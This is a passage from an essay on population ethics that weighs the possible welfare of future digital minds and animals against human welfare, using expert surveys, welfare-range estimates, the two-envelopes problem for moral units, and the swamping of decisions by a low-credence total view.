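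The threshold for p × w is one in a thousand in the Solar System scenario, because Newberry's digital total there is a thousand times his biological one, and one in a billion in the Milky Way scenario. Someone can therefore be very doubtful about digital minds and still find that they dominate the calculation.

Doubts about the moral standing of digital minds don't average out across the population, because if computers cannot feel anything, none of the digital lives matter. A 1 per cent chance that 10¹⁸ beings matter has the same expected value as 10¹⁶ beings that certainly do, but a donor who acts for the larger group has a 99 per cent chance of helping nobody.

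Uncertainty about whether the lives are good can weaken the argument more, because it can bring the total to zero or below. If p and w are each 10 per cent, the digital lives count for as much as 10¹⁶ human lives. Suppose they will either all be good or all be equally bad. At even odds they add nothing in expectation, and all the expected value comes from the 10¹⁴ biological lives. Nobody can estimate the probability that digital lives are good to within two percentage points, but a difference that small can change the sign of the total. At 51 per cent, the whole future is worth about 3 × 10¹⁴ good human lives in expectation. At 49 per cent, it is worth about minus 10¹⁴, and someone who accepts the total view should expect the survival of civilisation to make things worse.

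Possible good and bad lives can cancel out in expected value even when the odds are far from even. If the bad lives would be four times as bad as the good ones are good, a 20 per cent chance of bad lives cancels an 80 per cent chance of good ones.

The choice of moral theory can also change the sign of the expected value, so people who agree on every fact and probability can still disagree about whether these minds should exist. Under asymmetric person-affecting views, we have reason to avoid creating miserable lives but no matching reason to create happy ones (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*). Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the digital lives are good and a 10 per cent chance that they are equally bad. With the same p and w, their expected value is plus 8 × 10¹⁵ human lives on the total view, but minus 10¹⁵ on the simplest asymmetric view, which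 ignores the happy possibility.

All this weakens the case for increasing the number of future minds. It is less of a problem for attempts to improve their lives, because preventing misery and adding happiness are both improvements, but those attempts require knowing how to do so. Birnbaum (2026), in *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*, puts the default welfare of AI systems, and how much anyone can change it, at the top of his list of open questions. After a conference on AI welfare, he thought that the stakes could be enormous and that the available means of influence were weaker than he had supposed, partly because there are no reliable signs of what an AI system feels, if it feels anything.

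### What experts expect

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence of expert opinion. It surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Participants gave probabilities and explained their reasoning in writing.

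The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. Participants were asked to count only those with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's, so their answers already combine judgements about consciousness and capacity for welfare. One participant expected many minds below that threshold to come first.

The median participant thought it 90 per cent likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 73 per cent likely that someone will eventually create one. The median probabilities for creation by a given year were:

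| By | 2025 | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 4.5% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 65% |

In their written answers, participants most often named a catastrophe as what might prevent digital minds from being created. They would presumably have given digital minds a higher probability if they had assumed that civilisation survives, which is the relevant assumption for estimating the value of a surviving civilisation.

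For 2040, the median estimate was about 50 per cent among both the digital minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35 per cent among the philosophers and other academics, and 15 per cent among the forecasters. The forecasters had the most practice at prediction, but there were only seven of them, too few to prove much. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who find digital minds plausible or important.

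Some questions asked participants to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. On that assumption, the median participant expected the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds to match that of a billion humans within five years of the first one, and of a trillion humans within ten. This is very fast compared with Shiller's optimistic projection for 2050 of 284 billion digital minds, with or without feelings. The average time to reach a trillion was almost 500 years, even excluding participants who answered "never", because a few others expected growth to take centuries or longer.

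The 52 people who answered disagreed about whether these minds would fare well. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive), the median answer was 5 and the mean 4.4, and 20 per cent expected a negative balance. Optimists thought that developers might design digital minds to be happy, that happy ones might work and sell better, and that digital minds might be able to alter themselves to avoid suffering. Pessimists expected companies to design for usefulness and neglect welfare, users to treat the minds as tools, and training by reward and punishment to be painful. A mildly positive answer is weak evidence about expected value, because the scale doesn't measure how bad the bad cases would be.

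Other surveys had more participants but fewer questions. According to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public, whose median estimates gave AI systems a 25 to 30 per cent chance of having subjective experience by 2034. In both groups, the median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2050, the same as in the expert survey. This agreement makes it less likely that the expert survey's date merely reflects who took part, though none of these groups has much evidence to go on.

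*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports a more recent survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, which was mainly about consciousness in infants but also asked which groups have some conscious members. Fourteen respondents (6 per cent) chose current AI systems and 97 (39 per cent) chose future ones. These figures are much lower than a median of 90 per cent for possibility in principle, but they are hard to compare with it because respondents could not say that they were unsure. Someone who thought conscious AI 40 per cent likely might well have left the box empty.

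### Minds with more capacity for welfare than ours

Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a being that gains more from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could make such beings real. They prefer the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. A "super-patient" is a being whose interests count for more than equally strong human interests because it has a higher moral status. Whether super-patients are possible is controversial, since many people think humans already have full moral status and nothing could have more. The case for super-beneficiaries assumes only that a digital mind's status could equal ours.

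They describe nine ways in which a digital mind, or a population of them, could get more welfare from the same resources. Some of these depend mostly on engineering. Software is quick to copy, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in years as a human population does in centuries. Digital minds may also need less energy than people. If the energy that supports one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would sustain 120 times as much life.

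Speed is another advantage. Because electronic circuits run much faster than neurons, Shulman and Bostrom think a humanlike digital mind could probably think thousands of times faster than we do, and so live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice as much hardware, at least until speeds approach the limits of the technology, so speed alone does not yield more experience per unit of computing. But it lets an existing mind benefit greatly from extra resources, and that benefit counts even on person-affecting views that see no value in creating new minds.

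Other routes to high welfare in digital minds depend on what welfare is. If it consists of pleasure, designers could remove the boredom and tolerance that wear out human enjoyment. They might also create pleasures more intense than any human can feel. Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary reason to think this is possible. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a few seconds in a fire, but no single meal or mating gains it anything comparable, so natural selection favored intense pain more strongly than intense pleasure. If welfare consists of satisfied preferences, a digital mind could want something very easy to satisfy, such as that there be at least fourteen stars. Many philosophers would not count that as welfare, but designers could give digital minds more ordinary desires, such as for company or achievement, and satisfy them in virtual worlds with few resources.

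The size of minds also affects how much welfare a given amount of resources can produce. If welfare rises more slowly than the resources needed to build a larger mind, huge numbers of tiny minds would produce the most, and insects may already have more total capacity for welfare than humanity. If welfare rises faster, a few giant minds would be best. Human-sized minds would be the most efficient only if this relationship happened to change at about our size, which Shulman and Bostrom think would be a suspicious coincidence.

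No one has measured any of these advantages, and some overlap with the population estimates. Newberry's digital population estimates already account for the energy efficiency of computers, so multiplying them by a factor for digital minds' low resource needs may count the same advantage twice.

Caviola and Saad asked survey participants what share of digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to individuals with more than a thousand times a human's capacity. The most common answer was zero and the median was 7.5 per cent. Some participants doubted that welfare grows in proportion to computing power, and others doubted that "a thousand times a human's capacity" means anything. These answers are only slight evidence against Shulman and Bostrom's claims, which are about what is possible once technology matures. Their definition of super-beneficiaries also includes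 a population of minds that have human-level feelings but need few resources to run, which the survey's definition excludes.

Person-affecting views would count super-beneficiaries once they existed. Under simple utilitarianism, humanity should then give them all its resources. Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise could satisfy nearly everyone. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent, the outcome would be about 99.99 per cent as good as possible by utilitarian standards. By ordinary human standards, it might be over 90 per cent as good as humans keeping everything, since 0.01 per cent of an astronomically rich civilisation's wealth would far exceed what people have today. They admit that the harder problem is maintaining this arrangement once digital minds outnumber humans.

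### Comparing animals with humans

Animals are the only non-human minds for which researchers have tried to estimate welfare capacity in detail. The best-known figures are in *Rethink Priorities’ Welfare Range Estimates* (Fischer 2023), which reports on eleven farmed species. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states it can be in at a given time. It does not measure where between those two states the animal usually is. A chicken whose welfare can run from −9 to 1 has the same range as one whose welfare can run from −5 to 5, but the first chicken's worst state is much worse than its best state is good.

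The project's researchers assumed that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experiences (hedonism) and that equal amounts of welfare count equally in any species. No instrument measures how intense a pleasure or pain is, so they listed traits that might indicate intensity, such as anxiety-like behaviour or the ability to unlearn a rewarded response, and searched the scientific literature for evidence of over 100 such traits.

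Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* describes the calculation. If the literature suggested that a species likely has a trait, the program drew a probability between 75 and 100 per cent and used it to determine at random whether the animal had the trait. It counted traits without evidence as absent. After repeating this 10,000 times for each species, it compared the animal's score with that of humans, who by assumption have every trait. Duffy gave equal weight to models that scored the traits in different ways. The program also adjusted for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than we do. Finally, it multiplied the result by the probability that the animal is sentient.

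These are the resulting estimates for three of the species, with the human welfare range set at 1.

| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

The median for chickens compares intensity at a moment, so it does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. A comparison of whole lives also has to include how long they last. In an example from Rethink Priorities, an animal that has half a human's range and lives for 10 years has one sixteenth of the lifetime capacity of a human who lives for 80. The figures also already allow for doubt about sentience, so a reader who discounts shrimp again because they may feel nothing is counting that doubt twice.

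An expected-value calculation uses the mean, and for shrimp the mean is much higher than the median. In a version of the estimates that also gives some weight to neuron counts, Duffy reports a median of 0.029 and a mean of 0.19. For chickens the two are almost identical. The less researchers know about a species, the more its mean depends on the chance that it feels as much as we do. These means also depend on treating the human range as the fixed unit.

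Critics say the method favours animals. *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* lists choices that raised the results: assuming hedonism, giving little weight to neuron counts, and treating a behaviour as equal evidence of intense feeling in a pig and a person. Pigs have about one two-hundredth as many neurons as humans, yet their median welfare range is about half the human figure. The post estimates that other choices could have lowered the medians by a factor of between 5 and 500. Fischer replied that the question is whether the choices were wrong, and that several others had worked against animals, such as counting unstudied traits as absent. He also pointed out that giving 20 per cent credence to the hypothesis that animals have no welfare range would not cut the estimates by anything like a factor of ten. That is correct, since moving a fifth of an average's weight to zero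 lowers the average by only a fifth. But the calculation does not show how much weight each hypothesis deserves, and one commenter called the project's weights close to arbitrary.

Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities’s Moral Weights Project*, adds that many traits come in degrees. Shrimp and bonobos are both social, but a bonobo's social life is probably far more complex. Using 5,000 traits instead of a few dozen might also widen the gap between species. A member of the project agreed with these limitations and called the models "toy models" that no one should trust on their own. This researcher thinks they make sense only alongside a more general argument that if welfare is all pleasure and pain, there is little reason to expect large differences between species, and the burden of proof falls on anyone who claims them.

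Researchers disagree about how much animals matter compared with humans. Bruns and Davies (2022), in *Moral Weights of Animals, Considering Viewpoint Uncertainty*, sampled from the main positions in the scholarly literature and got a 90 per cent interval for an animal's moral weight that ran from zero to equal to a human's. In *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, Višak argues that the view that all sentient species have the same capacity for welfare is at least as plausible as the view that their capacities differ.

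The range of estimates is wide enough to affect practical conclusions about animals, but digital minds may dominate the calculation even at the low end. Dividing the chicken median by 500, the largest correction the critics suggest, leaves about 0.0007. If digital lives had that expected weight, and the 10¹⁸ of them on Earth went well, they would still count for seven times as much as the 10¹⁴ biological ones. But there is no good reason to apply a chicken's figure to a computer. The project's method starts from the functions of pleasure and pain in evolved animals, and Mogensen and colleagues know of few theories that would identify good or bad feelings in a machine built differently.

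### Giving weight to doubtful minds

The philosopher Jeff Sebo argues that the capacity to be harmed or benefited is enough for moral standing, and that when there is a real chance a being has that capacity, we should err on the side of including it. According to *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), Sebo and Robert Long proposed in a 2023 paper that an AI system deserves moral consideration if there is at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is conscious. They argued that some systems will meet this threshold by 2030. They thought the true probability was much higher than 0.1 per cent, but used the low figure to be generous to sceptics. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested in 2023 that a probability of 5 to 10 per cent might be reasonable for the language models of that time, which is at least fifty times the threshold.

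A being that might matter morally should get some consideration even if it probably doesn't matter, just as a bicycle is worth locking even if it probably won't be stolen. This principle doesn't settle how much consideration the being should get. One natural answer is to weight its interests by the probability that it has any, so that a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of mattering, and otherwise like a person, counts for a thousandth of a person.

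If each digital mind counts for a thousandth of a person, the implications for the next few decades are fairly modest. Shiller's moderate projection of 2.2 billion digital minds in 2045 would count for 2.2 million people. But the total weight grows with the population, and critics object that enough minds of very doubtful moral standing can then outweigh everyone whose standing is not in doubt. At the same discount, 10¹⁸ digital lives count for 10¹⁵ human ones, ten times the biological total for Earth. The problem already arises with shrimp. According to Birnbaum, people slaughter around 450 billion of them a year. Multiplying by the median weight of 0.031 gives 14 billion, more than the number of humans alive, although a proper comparison would also account for shrimp's shorter lives.

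Wrongly attributing feelings to machines also harms others. Mogensen and colleagues note that if the machines feel nothing, people will have spent effort on software with the moral status of a laptop when they could have helped other beings.

The threshold does not solve the problem. If chances below 1 in 1,000 counted for nothing, lowering the probability from 0.1 to 0.09 per cent would reduce the weight of those 10¹⁸ lives from 10¹⁵ to zero. Sebo and Long need the threshold only to show that some AI systems deserve consideration, and a being below it can still matter.

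Sebo replies that non-humans may have a very large claim on us in total, but that we need not always act as though only the total mattered. In *The Moral Circle* (2025), he rejects the general assumption that humans come first, but allows people to give humans some priority for practical reasons, such as closeness and social ties. He draws on duties and virtues as well as consequences, so adding up expected welfare is only part of how he thinks we should decide.

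Favouring other humans is sensible for people now, who know far more about how to help each other than how to help a possible mind in a computer. But this reason gives humans less protection as circumstances change. Shulman and Bostrom observe that an appeal to social ties would also favour digital minds that work as our assistants and advisers, since we might be closer to them than to strangers on the other side of the world.

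The form of the priority also matters. If it multiplies the interests of people alive today by a fixed number, a large enough population still outweighs them. Counting 8 billion people a thousand times each gives 8 × 10¹², less than a hundredth of the 10¹⁵ above. If the priority instead lets people reserve a share of their effort for those close to them, regardless of how many other minds there are, it survives any increase in numbers. But that permission needs a justification from outside the expected-value calculation.

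## How the choice of unit changes a moral comparison

Every calculation so far has measured the welfare of an animal or a digital mind in units of human welfare. Someone who is unsure of the conversion rate takes an average of the possible rates. But if she had measured human welfare in units of animal welfare instead, the same beliefs could have led her to the opposite choice. Brian Tomasik shows this with an example about elephants in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering.

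### Two elephants and one human

In Tomasik's example, two elephants and a human are about to feel the same temporary pain. A bystander can press only one of two buttons, one that spares the human and one that spares both elephants. She considers two views equally likely, that every animal's pain counts the same and that pain counts in proportion to brain size. Tomasik supposes that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. A better estimate gives elephants 257 billion neurons, about three times the human number, with 98 per cent of them in the cerebellum, but he keeps the outdated figure so that the example still works.

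| Option and unit | Pain counts equally | Pain counts by brain size | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing the elephants (sparing the human = 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Sparing the human (sparing the two elephants = 1) | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |

If the bystander measures value in human units, sparing the elephants is worth 1.25 and sparing the human is worth 1, so she should spare the elephants. If she keeps the same beliefs but uses the pair of elephants as the unit, sparing the human is worth 1.25 and sparing the elephants is worth 1, so she should spare the human.

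This is called the two-envelopes problem, after an older puzzle about money. One envelope contains twice as much as the other, and a person who has picked one at random may swap it for the other. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, swapping is equally likely to gain or lose her $10, so it makes no difference on average. Yet the other envelope holds either half or twice as much as hers, which averages 1.25 times her amount, so it seems she should swap, and then swap back for the same reason. This argument fails because "her amount" means $10 when she doubles it and $20 when she halves it.

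More generally, the average of a ratio is not the inverse of the average of its reciprocal. Suppose an animal counts for either a or b humans, with equal odds. On average it counts for (a + b)/2 humans, and a human counts for (1/a + 1/b)/2 animals. If these two averages agreed, their product would be 1. In fact

(a + b)/2 × (1/a + 1/b)/2 = 1 + (a − b)²/(4ab)

which is more than 1 whenever a and b differ. The further apart the two possibilities are, the worse the conflict becomes.

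For digital minds, comparisons made in different units could give very different results. In an invented case, a digital mind has a 10 per cent chance of counting as much as 1,000 humans and a 90 per cent chance of counting a thousandth as much as one human.

| Value and unit | Favourable case (10%) | Unfavourable case (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital mind (human = 1) | 1,000 | 0.001 | about 100 |
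| Human (digital mind = 1) | 0.001 | 1,000 | about 900 |

One digital mind outweighs 100 humans on the first line, and one human outweighs 900 digital minds on the second. Switching from the human unit to the digital one divides every value in the favourable case by 1,000 and multiplies every value in the unfavourable case by 1,000. The unfavourable case therefore counts a million times more relative to the favourable case than it did before, although its probability is still 90 per cent.

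Using the geometric mean would remove the contradiction. Here it makes a digital mind worth about 0.004 humans and a human worth about 250 digital minds, which are equivalent. But the geometric mean is not an expected value, and it gives digital minds zero value if there is any chance that they don't matter.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about values

Tomasik thinks the problem can be solved when the doubt is purely factual. Suppose the bystander must choose between a minute of happiness for one human and for two elephants, and is sure that happiness consists of neurons firing in certain parts of the brain. Scientists have measured this firing in humans, and the total for one human is 1. They know less about elephants, and the total for two is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. The elephants are then worth 1.25 on average and the human 1. Using the elephants as the unit would repeat the envelope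 mistake, because the unit would equal 0.5 in one case and 2 in the other.

When the doubt is about values, no measurement can determine the unit. A view on which the human counts for 1 and the two elephants for 0.5 still recommends the same actions if all its values are multiplied by 1,000. Averaging the original version with the equal-weight view gives 1 for the human and 1.25 for the elephants. Averaging the multiplied version with the equal-weight view gives 500.5 and 251, so the human now counts for more. Tomasik thinks no multiplier is correct, so he objects to averaging in such cases. He thinks someone torn between counting a chicken for two-thirds of a human and counting it for a tenth should not settle on 0.38. He would rather she divide her resources between the two views and spend each share as that view recommends.

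The choice of unit can determine whether a life is good on balance. Tomasik imagines Jim, who has a fairly painless childhood and dies of cancer at about 23 after months of suffering. On one view Jim's happiness outweighs his suffering ten to one, and on another his suffering outweighs his happiness ten to one. With his happiness fixed at 10 on both views, his suffering is either −1 or −100, and the expected value of his life at even odds is −40.5. With his suffering fixed at −1 instead, his happiness is either 10 or 0.1, and the expected value is about 4. Anyone unsure how to weigh suffering against happiness faces the same problem in deciding whether a future full of digital minds is worth having.

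In 2018 Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy described how the problem affects dividing money between people and farm animals. A donor might think it equally likely that a chicken counts for 1 per cent as much as a human and that it counts for nothing, which averages 0.5 per cent. In one of Karnofsky's hypothetical cases, $500 improves either 500,000 years of chicken life or one year of human life, so spending it on chickens does 2,500 times as much expected good. If the donor uses a chicken as the unit instead, a human counts for 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second. If that number is a billion, the average is about 500 million, and spending the money on humans does about 1,000 times as much expected good. Karnofsky found the human unit more intuitive but had no clear principle for choosing it.

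### Human experience as the unit

Michael St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, proposes that people know how bad pain is from feeling it, without needing a theory of the brain. If scientists found that humans have 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion, a toothache would still hurt and matter as much as before. But people don't know how far a chicken or a machine has anything like the same experience.

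St. Jules compares this to discovering that ice is a form of water. Someone who valued water for its own sake would conclude that the world contained more of it than she had thought, but she would have no reason to value the water in her well any less. He likewise holds the value of human welfare constant and lets the animal's weight vary with the evidence. Using chickens as the unit has a further problem. If chickens don't matter at all, a human is worth infinitely many of them, so any chance that they don't matter makes the average value of a human in chicken units infinite too.

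Using a human's moral weight as the unit tends to favour animals. Suppose that, whatever moral reason applies to a human, there is at least a 50% chance that a similar reason applies to a chicken with at least a hundredth of the strength. The chicken's expected weight is then at least 0.005 of the human's.

Some doubts remain even when comparing human experiences. A person might think that a frustrated desire is equally likely to matter half as much as a certain pain or twice as much. Whichever is used as the unit, the other then matters 1.25 times as much in expectation. St. Jules would do the calculation separately with each unit and combine the results by some method that needs no common scale. He is also less convinced that his approach can compare the total view with person-affecting views, since they may differ about what has value.

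An intelligent alien could make the same argument for its own species. Suppose a human and an alien are drifting away from their ships, and the remaining crew can save only one of them. Each species thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other has the same capacity for welfare as its own, a 25 per cent chance that it has a tenth as much, and a 25 per cent chance that it has ten times as much. Each species then puts the expected value of one member of the other at 3.025 of its own members, so each crew would rescue the stranger even if its own companion were closer. Digital minds could disagree with us in the same way. In the invented case above, people would count a digital mind as 100 humans, while a digital mind with the same credences would count a human as 900 of its own kind.

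St. Jules answers that neither side has made a mistake. Each side knows its own pain at first hand and cannot feel the other's, so the two have different evidence. They may also mean slightly different things by "suffering". He compares them to two utilitarians who disagree about whether welfare is pleasure or satisfied desire. If the crews can communicate, they can agree that each will look after its own members.

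Critics support this objection by imagining a being that does not yet know which species it belongs to. The being can predict that once it finds out, it will make a small sacrifice to help the other species, whichever that is. Everyone would be better off in expectation if it did not, so the being should want to rule out the sacrifice in advance. St. Jules replies that no human has ever been in this position, because people form their idea of suffering from their own experience of it.

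A fuller answer would start with probabilities for how intense human experience might have been, then use its actual intensity to revise the estimate for aliens. Similarly, in the two-envelope problem, a person who opens her envelope and finds an unusually large sum has reason to think she holds the larger one. But nobody has a principled way to choose the starting probabilities for experience. People deciding on the evidence they have can reasonably use the human unit, although this gives an alien or a digital mind no reason to adopt their answer.

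### Welfare-range estimates

Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, argues that Tomasik's problem doesn't undermine Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges, which are averages over many models. He agrees that averages can mislead when the unit stands for different amounts in different cases, as with the envelopes.

Expected values can mislead when someone learns a ratio but not which of the two quantities to revise. Suppose a donor thinks that charity A does 10 units of good and charity B does 2. She then learns that the true ratio of A to B is equally likely to be 10 to 1 or 1 to 2. If she keeps her figure for A, B does either 1 or 20 units, which averages 10.5 and puts B slightly ahead. If she keeps her figure for B, A does either 20 or 1, which also averages 10.5 but puts A far ahead. Some moral theories may have no common scale, in which case their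 values can't be compared.

Shiller thinks the project avoids these difficulties because it assumes hedonism throughout and uses a fixed scale, on which 0 is the value of not existing as a subject of welfare and 1 is the human welfare range. New evidence about the ratio between humans and chickens therefore always changes the figure for chickens, not the one for humans. A person with a migraine will feel no better or worse after learning how her pain compares with a chicken's. The project's models differ on what brain size or behaviour indicates about feelings, which is a factual question.

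This seems right for the estimates as they stand, but it assumes that people know the range of their own feelings by introspection, and most people have never felt the worst pain they are capable of. The defence also does not extend to someone who thinks that complex minds matter more even if they don't feel anything more intensely, since that is a moral view. Shiller also would not straightforwardly apply the method to non-biological systems. Fischer and Sebo (2023), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, consider comparisons between humans and AI systems difficult but potentially tractable.

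### Multiplier arguments

Donors often use a shortcut that hides the choice of unit. If cause B does more than 100 times as much good as cause A on some unusual assumptions, a donor with at least 1 per cent credence in those assumptions should apparently support B, even if B achieves nothing when they are false.

This multiplier argument works if A does the same amount of good whether or not the assumptions are true. Otherwise it can favour either programme. Suppose that A and B each do either 1 or 1,000 units of good per dollar, independently and with even odds. A quarter of the time B does 1,000 times as much good as A, half the time they do the same, and a quarter of the time B does a thousandth as much. The average ratio of B's good to A's is about 250, and so is the average ratio of A's to B's. The donor should instead average the difference in good per dollar, which gives zero.

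In a more realistic case, a donor thinks hedonism has an even chance of being true. If it is true, a health programme for people is worth 1 and a programme for farm animals is worth 500. If it is false, people's wish to go on living matters a great deal, so the health programme is worth 1,000 and the animal programme is worth 1. The health programme has the higher expected value, 500.5 against 250.5, even though the animal programme is 500 times better if hedonism is true.

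The foundation director's calculation was also a multiplier argument. She had a credence of 0.1 that digital minds matter as much as people, and assumed that a human life is worth the same whether or not digital minds matter. If a human life were worth about 111 times as much when digital minds don't matter, saving 1,000 people would tie with the distant option. Her assumption is easy to defend if she doubts that computers can feel, because human pain is just as bad either way, but harder to defend if she doubts that feelings are what give a life its value.

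### Levels of feeling and intensity of feeling

Even with the human as the unit, an animal's weight still has to be estimated. In *The acuity problem*, Jim Buhler (2026) argues that most of the evidence about animals' welfare ranges is really evidence about their acuity, the number of different levels of pleasure and pain they can feel. Buhler imagines a man named Loïc who can feel slight discomfort in a warm room and unbearable agony, but nothing in between. Loïc has low acuity and a wide range. A creature that could distinguish trillions of pains, none worse than a pinprick, would have high acuity but a narrow range of pain.

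Researchers often expect animals that face more complicated choices to have more intense feelings, since they must rank more problems by urgency. Buhler replies that ranking requires more levels of feeling, but not necessarily stronger feelings. An ant might have a mild pain for hunger and a strong one for starvation. If it is mildly hungry and sees a leaf floating on a puddle, it may take a fatal risk, because its fear of drowning is only as strong as its hunger. Evolution could correct this by adding a level between the two. It could also add a third, worse pain for starvation and use the existing strong pain for dangers such as drowning. Both changes increase acuity, but only adding the worse pain widens the range.

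Acuity and range might still be correlated. Needlessly severe pain could distract an animal from its other needs, or require a brain that uses more resources, so simple animals may have evolved to manage with mild pain. Buhler answers that pain should override everything else in an emergency, and that nobody knows whether intense feelings require more resources than subtle ones. Alonso and Schuck-Paim respond in *When feeling is worth it* that an alarm signal can be strong without being an intense feeling, because even very simple organisms escape threats by mechanisms that involve no feeling. This is some reason to doubt that simple animals feel extreme pain, but it does not provide a numerical estimate.

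Donors need a number to compare species. On assumptions that Buhler takes from the researcher Hayley Clatterbuck, insects should have priority over chickens if a chicken's range is less than about 8.5 times an insect's, and chickens should have priority otherwise. Buhler thinks the evidence leaves us deeply unsure whether the ratio is above or below that threshold. He argues in *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point* that proof of insect sentience would not settle the question, because the answer depends on how much insects can feel. He also rejects assigning even odds, because having no idea is different from having a credence of 0.5. If he is right, the weights are largely indeterminate, and so are many of the decisions that depend on them.

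This does not support favouring humans, because it undermines confidence in low weights as much as in high ones. Acuity is an even poorer guide for machines. A program can store a reward as a 32-bit number with over four billion possible values, but we cannot infer from this how intensely the program feels, if it feels anything.

### Conclusions that hold in any unit

Changing the unit multiplies all the values under a given hypothesis by the same positive number, so it cannot overturn a conclusion that holds under every hypothesis. Tomasik points out that insects have more neurons in total than humans do, so they outweigh us whether each animal counts equally or each neuron does. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) similarly finds that if each mammal counts in proportion to its cortical neurons, the background population is still significantly larger than the present human one.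 These conclusions may fail if moral weight grows faster than the number of neurons, for example as the square of that number.

Some conclusions about digital minds are also robust. Suppose a person thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a digital life counts as much as a human one, and a 99 per cent chance that it counts a millionth as much. The table applies these probabilities to two of Newberry's scenarios.

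| Scenario | Biological lives | Digital lives | Result in human units | Result in digital units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ | Digital lives ahead by a factor of 100 | Biological lives ahead by a factor of 99 |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ | Digital lives ahead by a factor of 10 million | Digital lives ahead by a factor of about 1,000 |

In the Milky Way scenario, digital lives outweigh biological ones in both units because there are enough of them to do so even if each counts for a millionth of a biological life. In the Earth scenario there are too few, so the result depends on the unit. If the lower weight is zero, no number of digital lives can outweigh the biological ones on every hypothesis.

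A small probability that computers can feel can still matter greatly when multiplied by a large population, because the doubt is about a fact and St. Jules's reason for using the human unit applies. The same calculation is not warranted for a small credence that their feelings matter morally until someone justifies the unit. But no unit is needed to conclude that computers deserve some consideration despite either doubt. If an engineer can prevent a program's possible suffering without making anyone else worse off, doing so is better on some hypotheses and worse on none.

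## How a moral theory held with low credence can decide the outcome

The foundation director was 99 per cent sure that the total view was false, yet that view decided her choice. Greaves and Ord prove that this does not depend on her particular figures. If a person follows the expected choiceworthiness rule and gives the total view any credence above zero, then in several kinds of decision she should do what the total view recommends when enough people are at stake, even if she thinks a rival view is much more likely to be true. Swamping, which Greaves and Ord call overpowering, occurs when a theory held with low credence decides the outcome because its stakes are high.

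Their proof assumes that the stakes can be compared across theories. It also leaves out theories on which one population can be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as another, and they admit that this is a fairly large restriction.

### Adding one person

The rivals to the total view include the two person-affecting views (presentism and necessitarianism) and three others. On the average view, a population's value is its members' average lifetime welfare. Variable-value views, which Thomas Hurka proposed, multiply that average by a number that rises with population size, but ever more slowly and never past a ceiling. Extra people therefore count almost fully in a small population and hardly at all in a large one. Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding up the results, and the total view is the version where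 that level is zero. With a critical level of 20, a life at welfare 30 adds 10 units of value, while a life at 10 subtracts 10 even though it is worth living.

The first of Greaves and Ord's three scenarios adds one person whose life is worth living but worse than average. The table shows the change in value when someone with a welfare of 10 joins a population with an average of 50. The variable-value row uses the multiplier 1000n/(n + 1000), where n is the number of people, and the critical-level row uses a critical level of 20.

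| View | 9 existing people | 999,999 existing people |
|---|---|---|
| Total | +10 | +10 |
| Average | −4 | −0.00004 |
| Variable-value | +9.5 | −0.04 |
| Presentism and necessitarianism | 0 | 0 |
| Critical-level | −10 | −10 |

On the average view, the newcomer makes things worse by lowering the average, but this effect shrinks as the population grows. On the total view, the newcomer adds 10 however many others there are. If someone has a credence of 1 per cent in the total view and 99 per cent in the average view, and counts a point on each view equally, the expected gain and loss are equal when there are 395 existing people. With more people than that, she should favour the addition. If she thinks a point on the average view matters a million times as much as a point on the total view, the threshold rises to about 396 million. There is a threshold at any exchange rate between the theories,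 unless the rate varies with population size.

Hurka designed variable-value views to resemble the total view when there are few people and the average view when there are many, because extra mediocre lives seem more welcome in a nearly empty world. A person who splits her credence between the total and average views shows the reverse pattern, siding with the total view when there are many people.

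### Extinction and space settlement

In the second scenario, a policy would make present people slightly better off but might cause human extinction. In the third, present people can make a sacrifice so that others will one day live on distant planets. On the total view, the value of preventing extinction or settling space grows in proportion to the number of future people, with no upper limit.

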